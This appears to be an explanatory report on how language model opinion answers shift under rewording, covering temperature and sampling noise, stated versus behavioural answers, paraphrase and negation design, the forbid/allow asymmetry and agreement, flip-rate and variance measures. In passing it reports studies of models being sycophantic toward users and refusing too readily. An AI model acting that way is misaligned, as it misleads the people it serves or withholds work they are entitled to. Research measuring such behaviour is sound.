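# How much language model answers change when a question is reworded, and whether actions are steadier than words

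## Stated answers, actions and what it means for either to be steady

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and then adjust them to follow instructions, so that they can hold a conversation, draft a report or operate other software. Researchers also give them questionnaires from political science and psychology, and publish the answers as a model's political leaning, personality or values. But the answers can change when somebody rewords a question, even if its meaning stays the same. A model that agrees with a policy in one phrasing may be neutral or opposed in another, which makes it hard to tell how much of the reported opinion comes from the model and how much from the wording.

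Another way to learn a model's position is to look at what it does, such as which side it takes in a letter, which of two tasks it picks, or what advice it gives. It is still unclear whether these actions are steadier than the model's answers to direct questions, though it is natural to expect so. The answer depends partly on how a model produces any reply.

### From a prompt to an answer

The text a user gives a model is the prompt. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, explains that the software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the computation,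 so even a whole essay is produced one token at a time.

For an opinion question, the same process can be very short. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave four small open models a series of policy statements, such as that event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate at the door. The models had to reply with a single digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Just before a model replies, its "opinion" consists of seven probabilities, one for each digit, and no digit need be much more probable than the others.

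Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature *T* as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 60%, the digit 4 a probability of 30% and the digit 6 a probability of 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising it above 1 brings them closer together. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of 5 approaches 100%.

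An identical prompt can give different answers because the software samples a new answer each time. This is sampling noise, and researchers usually deal with it by repeating the prompt. Huang and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and averaged them. In the models they tested, two answers to the same prompt typically differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale.

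Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers repeat more often, but it also hides how close the probabilities of the top answers were. The model in the example above would answer 5 every time, and so would a model that gave the digit 5 a probability of 99%. A slight rewording could change the first model's answer to 4 but would probably not affect the second's. Getting the same answer every time from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the answer will stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

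A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical output in practice either. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 with New York City. The texts differed because of rounding. The order in which a computer adds up a long sum slightly changes the rounded result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. When the team replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions matched.

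Differences this small matter most when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studied the same effect across several kinds of processor, found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The possible answers to a contested opinion question can easily have probabilities in that range.

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature of some leading models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave users no control over it, and developers who follow Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* leave the setting out of their requests because some values return an error. These Claude models also control when and how long they reason before replying, so chance can affect the output well before the first word of the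 answer. To separate sampling noise from the effect of wording in such a model, researchers have to ask each version of the question many times.

### Stated and behavioural answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it favours banning petrol cars from a city centre, and the model replies that it does. This is a stated answer, because the researcher asked for the model's view. A second researcher asks the same model to draft a letter to the city council about the ban, without saying which side to take. If the letter argues for the ban, a reader can infer a stance from it, so the letter is a behavioural answer. Here "stance" means the direction and strength of a position, and does not imply that the model holds beliefs as a person does.

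Both answers are text that the model generates by the same token-by-token process. This is also true when a model deletes a file or sends a message, because it writes a command that another program carries out. The difference between saying and doing lies in the task, and the model has no separate mechanism for actions that would make them inherently steadier than its words.

The behavioural answer needs an extra step, because somebody has to interpret the letter, and the interpretation can be wrong. The letter may support the ban because most letters on the subject in the training data did, or because the user's phrasing hinted at a preference. If the user had asked for a letter in favour, a favourable letter would show only that the model follows instructions.

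Economists draw a similar line between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models, treating the general principles a model endorses as its stated preferences and its decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed ones. The analogy is imperfect because a shopper who chooses a product gives up money, while a model that writes a letter gives up nothing obvious.

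Researchers also differ over what counts as a revealed preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, inferred revealed preferences from written dilemmas in which a model chose between two courses of action and nothing happened afterwards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test, in which twenty models chose between pairs of tasks and then had to perform the ones they had chosen. Both count as behavioural answers in this report, but the first is much closer to an ordinary questionnaire.

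### Reliability, validity and the match between words and actions

People who call a model's answer trustworthy may mean that the model gives it consistently, that it measures the right thing, or that it matches what the model does. Evidence for one of these properties is often poor evidence for another.

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result despite changes that should not matter. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes in reliability the consistency of answers when a prompt is repeated, their consistency when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and the agreement among several items that target one trait. An item is a single question or statement, regardless of its exact wording. Agreement among items does not show that answers will stay the same when a prompt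 is reworded. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, models often scored above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a maximum of 1 that shows how closely the items of a scale move together, but their answers still shifted when the prompt changed form.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues speak of political bias only when a model's answers stay consistent under rewording. They reasoned that a model whose answer depends on the formulation is reacting to features of the language, such as a choice of word or the position of an option. Inconsistent scores are also harder to interpret for language models than for people. Psychologists assume that a person's traits are fairly stable, so they blame inconsistent scores on the test. With a language model, as Ye and colleagues point out, the test may be poor, or the model may have no stable trait to measure.

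Validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that always picks the option labelled A on a political questionnaire will give the same answers under any rewording that leaves the labels alone, but its score won't measure its political views. Ye and colleagues describe research that found such a preference for A in political questionnaires. After the researchers corrected for it, the remaining answers looked random. Other models agreed with both a personality statement and its reverse.

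A test can also have reasonable validity but low reliability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study that found this for a moral questionnaire given to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4. This can happen when individual answers vary widely but their average is about right.

The clearest example of steady but uninformative answers is a model that always answers "neutral". Its answer stays the same when a question is reworded or repeated, so it passes every test of reliability. But its answers don't show which policies it would defend in a letter and which it would attack. Some real models come close to this. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them reply that the two were equal or that it depended. The share of such replies ranged from 48.2% to 100%, and at 100% the replies can't be used to rank the values.

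The same problem affects comparisons between models, though less severely. Huang and colleagues found that within each of two model families, the larger model reversed its position less often under rewording but also took a clear position less often. Gemma-3-4B had a clear leaning on nearly every statement, and Gemma-3-12B on only slightly more than half. The larger model may therefore seem steadier partly because it takes fewer positions, which makes a stability score hard to interpret without knowing how often the model took one.

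A model may describe itself consistently but behave differently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a 300-item questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The self-descriptions were very consistent, with an alpha of at least .930 on every scale. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between self-description and rating was .09, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Noise in the ratings explains little of this, because the correlations for four of the five scales stayed near zero after Contreras corrected for it.

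A match between what a model says and what it does can also mislead, because the model may act on a view only because its earlier statement is still in the text it is continuing. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared answers and behaviour both within one conversation and across separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the match was substantial within one conversation but collapsed across separate ones.

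### The hypothesis about action

Much of what the public hears about the character of language models is based on their stated answers. Models are often reported to lean left-liberal, for example, and Ceron and colleagues note that the studies behind this claim used political questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that questionnaires are an attractive safety check because they take far fewer resources than watching a model at work in medicine or finance, but that they help only if the answers predict behaviour. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, most research on model preferences has asked models what they would choose without attaching any consequences to the choice.

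The hypothesis is that a model's actions are a more reliable sign of its stance than its stated answers. This combines two claims. The first is about steadiness, that the letter about the petrol ban would take the same side across rewordings of the request more often than the direct answer would. The second is about validity, that the side the letter takes would be a better guide to what the model does elsewhere. The first claim could be true of a model without the second, for example if it wrote the same favourable letter every time out of a habit of supporting whatever proposal a user mentions.

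How steady a model's behaviour is depends on the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their tasks in separate conversations, models behaved almost the same way each time on a test of implicit bias. Their behaviour was only partly consistent on a test of honesty, and their sycophantic behaviour was not consistent at all. Rewording the tasks could have a different effect from repeating them in a new conversation. To compare actions with words directly, researchers have to reword the question and the task in the same ways and give both to the same model, and few studies have done so.

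## How researchers reword a question without changing its meaning

To measure the effect of wording, researchers need sentences that differ in their words but not in their meaning. They choose the items, rewrite each one, check that the meaning is the same, and add controls that help explain any change in the answers. If a careless rewrite changes the meaning, a model that gives a different answer may be responding to the new meaning rather than the new wording.

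### Choosing the items

Ceron and colleagues took their statements from voting advice applications, which are websites where people answer policy questions before an election and see which parties agree with them. Their dataset, ProbVAA, contains 239 statements from seven European countries, for example that the voting age should be 16 or that air traffic should be taxed more heavily. The parties' answers are public in most of the countries, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real parties without relying on a questionnaire designer's view of which answers are left-wing.

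The team chose items partly by whether they could reword them. They turned the Swiss application's 75 questions into statements and kept the 60 that a person could agree or disagree with. They also dropped three Hungarian items because the annotator could not find sentences with the opposite meaning.

### The item and the instruction around it

A prompt that asks for an opinion contains an item, such as the statement about vaccination certificates, and an instruction on what to do with it. Researchers can reword either, but if they reword both, they can't tell which change affected the answer. Huang and colleagues reworded only the statement, not the instruction, which told the model that it was a voter.

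*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early study of political bias in language models, ran one test with six extra instructions and another in which six paraphrasing programs reworded the statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied more factors separately, including the phrasing of the instruction, its language, the order of the answer options and the persona assigned in the prompt. Each factor changed the models' scores on the Political Compass, a popular test that places people on an economic and a social axis.

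Instructions can be harder to reword without changing their meaning than items. Of the six instructions Ceron and colleagues used, one asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and others asked whether the opinion in it was "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. A voter could think a tax beneficial overall and still oppose it as unfair, so different answers to these instructions are not necessarily inconsistent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reworded instructions for models that grade other texts, checked for this problem by having three annotators judge whether pairs of instructions called for the same task. This is a stricter test than whether the sentences look alike.

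The distinction between item and instruction also applies to behavioural answers. In a request to draft a letter about a petrol car ban, the description of the ban is the item and the request for a letter is the instruction.

### Changing words and changing grammar

A lexical rewording replaces words but keeps the sentence structure. Replacing "request" with "ask for" is a synonym substitution. Near-synonyms can differ in force, and "demand" sounds more aggressive than "request". An antonym substitution turns "Should shops be open on Sundays?" into "Should shops be closed on Sundays?", so a consistent model has to reverse its answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of substitution in yes/no questions, and also added phrases that seek agreement. A phrase like "don't you think" leaves the literal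 question intact but hints at the answer the questioner wants.

A syntactic rewording changes the grammar but keeps most of the words. Huang and colleagues added four such rewordings to the English version of ProbVAA. The table shows them for the vaccination statement, along with the two reversals already in ProbVAA. The table omits the statement's last two words, "upon entry".

| Version | Example | Number of statements |
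|---|---|---|
| Original | Organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate | 239 |
| Negation | Organisers of events should not be able to request a vaccination certificate | 239 |
| Semantic opposite | Organisers of events should be unable to request a vaccination certificate | 239 |
| Active/passive | Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organisers of events | 194 |
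| It-cleft | It is the vaccination certificate that organisers of events should be able to request | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | What the organisers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate | 238 |
| Support-verb construction | Organisers of events should be able to make a request for a vaccination certificate | 122 |

The passive moves the certificate to the front of the sentence and the organisers to the end. A cleft splits the sentence into two clauses to emphasise one part, here the certificate. A support-verb construction replaces a verb with a noun and a verb that has little meaning, so "request" becomes "make a request".

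The counts differ because not every sentence allows every change. For instance, many verbs have no matching noun, so only about half of the statements have a support-verb version. Comparing two kinds of rewrite therefore also means comparing partly different sets of policies.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the four new versions. Its instructions were to make only the one grammatical change, to keep names, numbers, negations and words such as "should", and to mark a statement as unsuitable if the change did not work. The researchers then checked every sentence by hand. Some of their published examples still break the rules. The instructions for clefts required "a" to stay "a", but the it-cleft in the table has "the vaccination certificate". The passive drops the article, so the clumsy English, as well as the passive, could affect a model's answer.

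Controlled rewrites can also be unlike anything users write. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of earlier work, which often changed only a prompt's formatting and so missed most of the variation in natural language. Huang and colleagues also tested their rewrites in pairs, in every combination except the two clefts together, because real sentences often combine several of the features they had isolated.

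### Reversing the meaning on purpose

A model that agrees or disagrees with everything looks stable under paraphrasing, as does one that always answers "neutral". Researchers therefore add versions of the question with the opposite meaning, because a model that follows the meaning should then reverse its answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards answering "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

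For ProbVAA, native speakers wrote two reversals of each statement. They wrote the negation by adding a word such as "not", and the semantic opposite by changing the main verb if they could, otherwise the key adjective, and otherwise as little as possible. The negation tests whether a model detects a single function word, while the opposite tests whether it detects a change in a content word.

People don't completely reverse their answers either when a statement is negated or replaced with its opposite. Ceron and colleagues asked six students to agree or disagree with 50 of the statements, each in four versions (original, paraphrased, negated and opposite). They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Kappa is 1 when two sets of answers are identical, about 0 when they match no more often than chance, and negative when they tend to be opposed.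 The students' average kappa was 0.90 between originals and paraphrases, but only -0.69 between originals and negations and -0.65 between originals and opposites.

Some of this shortfall may be carelessness, but some may be reasonable. A natural opposite of "air traffic should bear heavier taxes" is that it should bear lighter ones, and someone who likes the current tax will reject both. Even with a plain negation, a voter who doesn't care about vaccination certificates may reject both the claim that organisers should be able to request them and the claim that they should not. The students had no neutral option. It is therefore fairer to compare a model with the human figures than to expect a perfect reversal.

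### Checking that the meaning survived

ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each ProbVAA statement. Native speakers read 60 of the paraphrases, covering 20 statements, and found them correct in grammar and meaning. They also checked a sample of the machine translations into English. With the originals and the two reversals, the full set had 1,434 English sentences, and nobody checked most of them individually. The students' answers are some indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning, since a kappa of 0.90 would be unlikely if they had often changed it.

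Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, automated most of the checking for a large set of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and three filters followed:

1. A program counted the words that a paraphrase shared with the original and divided by the length of the shorter text. It kept only paraphrases with a result below 0.8, to remove trivial edits.
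2. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information.
3. Another model checked that each version implied the other.

The last check has to run in both directions because a statement about what event organisers may do implies the same statement about concert organisers, but not the reverse. People then judged about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, with 92 to 98% agreement depending on the dataset.

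All four grammatical rewrites in the table would fail the word-count filter, because each keeps at least 11 of the 13 words in the full vaccination statement. Faghih and colleagues therefore exclude much of what Huang and colleagues studied, and a model could be robust to one kind of rewording but not the other.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions using a model instructed to avoid negations, and kept the answer options in their original order. Ceron and colleagues generated random answers to every version of their statements to see how often a model with no stance would pass their tests.

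### A few controlled rewrites or several hundred

In *Yes, no, maybe?*, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on 500 paraphrases of each Political Compass statement. They criticised most previous studies for using fewer than ten. Even models that were highly stable overall gave the opposite answer to some paraphrases.

A small set can easily miss such cases. If one paraphrase in 50 reverses a model's answer to a statement, a random set of three paraphrases will contain no reversals about 94% of the time, while a set of 500 will contain about ten. A large set also shows more accurately how a model's answers to one item are distributed. Haller and colleagues could see, for example, that a model was much steadier on some statements than on others.

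But a large set of free paraphrases makes it harder to say why an answer changed. If a paraphrase replaces two words, reorders the clauses and uses a friendlier tone, any of these changes could be responsible. With a controlled rewrite, researchers know in advance what they changed, whereas Haller and colleagues looked for patterns afterwards. They related features of the sentences to the answers and found that models agreed more with statements that had a positive tone.

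Errors in the paraphrases also matter more when reversals are rare. In the example above, only 2% of the paraphrases reverse the answer, so if 2% had drifted in meaning, the drift alone could explain every reversal. To check, researchers would have to read the paraphrases that caused the reversals, which is much less work than reading all 500.

### When "the same meaning" is in doubt

Some rewrites pass every check but still suggest something different from the original. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" implies a contrast with something else, perhaps a negative test. Someone who thinks organisers should be able to ask for either could accept the original statement but hesitate over this version. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of meaning may remain in their rewrites.

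A passive sentence can blur who is responsible for an action, especially if it leaves out the person or body that acts. Rewording "the city should close the road" as "the road should be closed", for example, leaves out who should close it. Huang and colleagues therefore required the passive to name whoever acts, as "by organisers of events" does in the table. The organisers still come last, though, so a reader may pay them less attention.

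The best-known hard case comes from opinion polling. In a study published in 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy" and others whether it should "forbid" them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) repeated well-known psychology experiments, including this one, in 36 samples. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the experiment found the same effect in all 36, across ten countries and seven languages.

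Researchers have explained the gap in several ways. Rugg's study, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, suggested that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), Hippler and Schwarz attributed the gap to indifferent people, who answer "no" to both questions because they don't want to forbid the speech or endorse allowing it. They supported this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

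Rugg's figures would fit a public in which 54% opposed the speeches, 25% supported them and 21% were indifferent. Only the opponents would forbid the speeches, but both the opponents and the indifferent, 75% in total, would decline to allow them. The two questions would then give different results without anyone changing their mind or contradicting themselves.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the verb affects people's attitudes or only how they translate those attitudes into one of the available answers. If it affects only the translation, people can hold the same view and still answer differently. But the verb may also affect attitudes. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments on both sides of an issue. Their attitudes moved further from where they had started when the question was about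 forbidding something than when it was about allowing it.

Whether a rewording is neutral can also depend on who reads it. In a 1974 survey of Americans, 65.8% said they would let somebody make a speech against religion, and 71.7% said they would let that person have "the freedom" to make it. When Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven countries, the extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. Language models learn from text written in many countries, so it is unclear whose judgment should decide whether a rewording is neutral for them.

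Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, applied the forbid/allow test to language models. They wrote 40 pairs of questions based on American surveys and gave them to nine models that are now old. Some pairs differed by far more than a verb. In one, the first version asked whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the second asked whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. As a control, they also added typing errors that don't affect people's answers. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to some of these errors, so a shift after a change of verb was weak evidence that a model was responding to the connotations of "forbid".

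A changed answer counts less against a model the more the rewording could have changed the question's meaning. A typing error gives no reason to change an opinion, and the wording "make a request" gives hardly any. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to forbid a speech and when asked whether to allow it may be responding as an indifferent person would. But indifference can't explain answering "yes" to both, because that endorses two incompatible policies.

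## How the effect of wording is measured

Researchers can compare a model's answers to different wordings of an item by counting how often the answers match, counting how often they switch between agreement and disagreement, or measuring how far they move along the response scale. These methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model rates two policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each statement comes in three wordings.

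| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Item B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each score is both the average of many repeated answers to one prompt and the model's most common answer to it. Each change of wording lowers the score by a point, so wording clearly matters. But one common measure shows no agreement between the wordings, and another shows perfect stability.

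### Matching answers

The simplest measure is the share of identical answers, or observed agreement. For each item, researchers take every possible pair of wordings and work out the share of pairs with the same answer. If an item *i* has *n* wordings, and $n_{ij}$ of them get the answer *j*, this share is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

Averaging over all items gives the observed agreement, $\bar P$, which depends on how finely the researchers divide the answers. In the example it is 0%, because no two wordings of an item get the same score. If the researchers first group the scores into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", it rises to 67%, because one of item A's three pairs matches and all three of item B's do.

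The measured effect of rewording also depends on how a study defines consistency. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, a 2024 study, gave models moral dilemmas in five paraphrases and counted a case as consistent if at least four of the five answers agreed. By this definition, 75.9% of cases were consistent. A case with exactly four matching answers passes, although only six of its ten pairs of answers match.

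A model that always answers "neutral" has an observed agreement of 100%. In tasks with correct answers, researchers can detect this problem by also measuring accuracy. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same answer, the most common one, to every version of a prompt, and reported both accuracy and agreement. Opinions have no correct answers, so researchers must use reversed statements instead.

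### Agreement beyond chance

Two wordings can also get the same answer by luck. If a model ignored the question and said "yes" to a random 90% of prompts, 82% of its pairs would still match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, as Cohen's kappa does for two sets of answers. The statistician Joseph Fleiss designed it for several people who sort the same cases into categories, and researchers apply it to models by treating each version of a question as one of those people. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this with translations of mathematical problems. The formula is

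$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of all answers that fall into category *j*, so $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected if the model answered at random in those proportions. In the example, kappa is -0.20 for the exact scores and 0.45 for the three groups, though two items are far too few for a real study.

In the trolley study, 81% of pairs matched but kappa was 0.56. The study used a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.56 is moderate agreement. Landis and Koch based the scale's labels on their own opinion, so the labels are little help in deciding how much agreement is enough.

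Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all answers fall into one category. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, asked two people whether 200 paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. The two agreed on 89%, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.16. Each had said "yes" to more than 90% of the paraphrases, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which used five judges to classify requests for computer code, explains that in the extreme case the agreement expected by chance approaches 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, and kappa can turn slightly negative even though the judges rarely disagree.

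For a model that always answers "neutral", the kappa formula gives zero divided by zero. A low kappa can therefore mean that a model answers erratically or that it answers almost everything the same way. Researchers need the observed agreement to tell which.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers, so a move from 6 to 5 counts as much as a move from 6 to 1, unless researchers use weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more.

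### Changes of side

For a political opinion, a move from agreement to disagreement usually matters more than a move from "agree" to "slightly agree". The flip rate counts only changes of side, and only when both answers are clear:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the reworded answer is on the wrong side}}{\text{pairs in which both answers are clear}}$$

An answer is on the wrong side if it switches sides after a rewrite that keeps the question's meaning, such as a passive, or stays on the same side after one that reverses the meaning, such as a negation.

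To decide which answers were clear, Huang and colleagues converted each average to a scale from -1 to 1 by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3. They estimated the uncertainty of each average with a bootstrap. They drew 30 answers at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and did this 1,000 times to see how much the average varied. They counted an answer as clear only if the whole 95% confidence interval was above 0.1 or below -0.1, which is above 4.3 or below 3.7 on the original scale.

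If wording 1 is the original, the example has four pairs. The pair of 6 and 4 does not count because 4 is neutral. In each of the other three pairs, both answers are on the same side of neutral, so the flip rate is zero.

Without this rule, a model whose answers stay close to 4 would produce many flips from sampling noise alone. But the rule also leaves out movement into and out of neutrality. If a rewording moves a model from 7 to 4, the rule excludes the pair even though the model has lost a strong opinion. A much smaller move, from 4.6 to 3.4, counts as a flip if the repeated answers are consistent enough.

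The rule can exclude most of the data. Only 40% of Qwen3-14B's answers to one version of the statements were clear, so the rule excluded about 60% or more of the pairs involving that version. The flip rates of two models can therefore be based on largely different sets of statements.

### Distances between distributions

All the measures so far reduce the replies to a prompt to a single answer. The 1-Wasserstein distance compares the probabilities of all the possible answers. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it is the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For two distributions *p* and *q* on a seven-point scale,

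$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{d=1}^{7}\left|F_p(d)-F_q(d)\right|$$

where $F_p(d)$ is the probability of an answer of *d* or lower.

Suppose a model answers 4 with a probability of 30%, 5 with 60% and 6 with 10%. After a rewording, it answers 3 with a probability of 10%, 4 with 60% and 5 with 30%. The probability of answering 3 or lower rises by 10 percentage points, of answering 4 or lower by 40, and of answering 5 or lower by 10. These increases add up to 60 percentage points, so the distance is 0.6 of a point on the scale.

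Here the average also falls by 0.6, but the distance can measure changes that leave the average the same. If a model always answers 4 under one wording, and under another answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half, the average is 4 under both wordings but the distance is 3. The flip rate would exclude this pair because neither average is clearly on one side.

Huang and colleagues read the seven probabilities directly from the model, so sampling noise didn't affect the distance. Researchers who can't see the probabilities have to estimate them from repeated answers. Two batches of answers to the same prompt will then usually be some distance apart by chance, so a rewording counts as having an effect only if it produces a larger distance than that.

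Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that also uses answer probabilities but works for replies of any length. For *N* versions $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a prompt, with replies $y_1,\dots,y_N$, it is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where the sum covers every pair of different versions, in both orders, and $L_j$ is the number of tokens in reply *j*. The index takes the reply to one version and asks how much more or less probable that same reply is under another version. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 90% to 60%, the pair contributes 0.41, even though the most likely answer hasn't changed. But a long reply can also become less probable because the model would now express the same view in other words, so for free text a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the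 stance moved.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

A distance shows how far answers move, but not whether that movement is large compared with the differences between items. Kunievsky and Evans make this comparison by splitting the variance of the answers, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean.

Let $y_{ipr}$ be the *r*-th answer to wording *p* of item *i*. Let $m_{ip}$ be the average answer to that wording, $m_i$ the average for the item over all its wordings, and *m* the average of everything. The distance of any one answer from the overall average is then a sum of three steps:

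$$y_{ipr}-m = (m_i-m)+(m_{ip}-m_i)+(y_{ipr}-m_{ip})$$

Squaring both sides gives the squares of the three steps, plus products of different steps. The products average out to zero. For a given wording, for example, the repeated answers lie above and below $m_{ip}$ by amounts that cancel, while the other two steps stay fixed. Only the squares remain, and their averages are three variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(m_i)}_{\text{between items}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(m_{ip})\right]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{i,p}\left[\mathrm{Var}_r(y_{ipr})\right]}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

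E is the average over the variable in its subscript. Kunievsky and Evans call the three parts intent sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. They divide each by the total, so the shares add up to 1. Psychologists use similar components to calculate the generalisability coefficient, a measure of reliability.

The calculation for the example is short:

- **Between items:** the item averages are 5 and 2, and each is 1.5 away from the overall average of 3.5. The variance is 1.5² = 2.25.
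- **Wording:** within each item, the three scores are 1 above, equal to and 1 below the item's average. The variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.
- **Sampling noise:** suppose that repeated answers to the same prompt have an average variance of 0.1.

The total is 3.02. Wording accounts for about 22% of it, the difference between items for 75% and sampling noise for 3%.

### From a variance to a typical shift

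A wording variance of 0.67 is hard to picture because its unit is squared points. Researchers can convert it into the typical difference between two wordings of the same item. Let *X* and *X′* be the average scores for two wordings drawn independently at random, and let *V* be the wording variance. The difference between them is the difference of their distances from the item's average *m*, so

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(X-X')^2\right]=\mathrm{E}\left[(X-m)^2\right]+\mathrm{E}\left[(X'-m)^2\right]-2\,\mathrm{E}\left[(X-m)(X'-m)\right]=V+V-0=2V$$

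The last term is zero because the draws are independent, so a high score for one wording doesn't make a high score for the other any more or less likely. Each wording's deviation from the item's average contributes *V*, which makes the typical difference $\sqrt{2V}$. In the example, this is $\sqrt{1.33}$, or about 1.15 points. A rewording typically moves the answer by more than a point on a seven-point scale, even though the flip rate is zero.

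The figure of 1.15 includes the chance of drawing the same wording twice, when the difference is zero. The three pairs of different wordings differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, and their typical difference, calculated in the same way, is 1.41. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 when calculating the wording variance also gives 1.41, and is the usual choice if the three wordings are a sample from many possible ones. Huang and colleagues compared only two versions at a time, the original and one rewrite. They used half the squared difference between the two averages as the wording variance, so $\sqrt{2V}$ equals the typical difference between them.

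"Typical" here means the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large shifts extra weight. A one-point shift on every statement produces the same wording variance as a two-point shift on a quarter of the statements and none on the rest, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the individual items.

If a rewrite reverses the meaning, its score has to be mirrored first, so that a 2 becomes a 6. Otherwise a model that reversed its answers perfectly would appear very sensitive to wording.

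### Why a share of variance can mislead

The share of variance due to wording depends on the items as well as the model. If item B had scored 7, 6 and 5 instead of 3, 2 and 1, the variance between the two items would have been only 0.25. The wording variance would still have been 0.67 and the typical shift 1.15 points, but wording's share would have risen from 22% to 66%. A questionnaire of similar statements will therefore make a model look more sensitive to wording than one that covers a wide range of topics.

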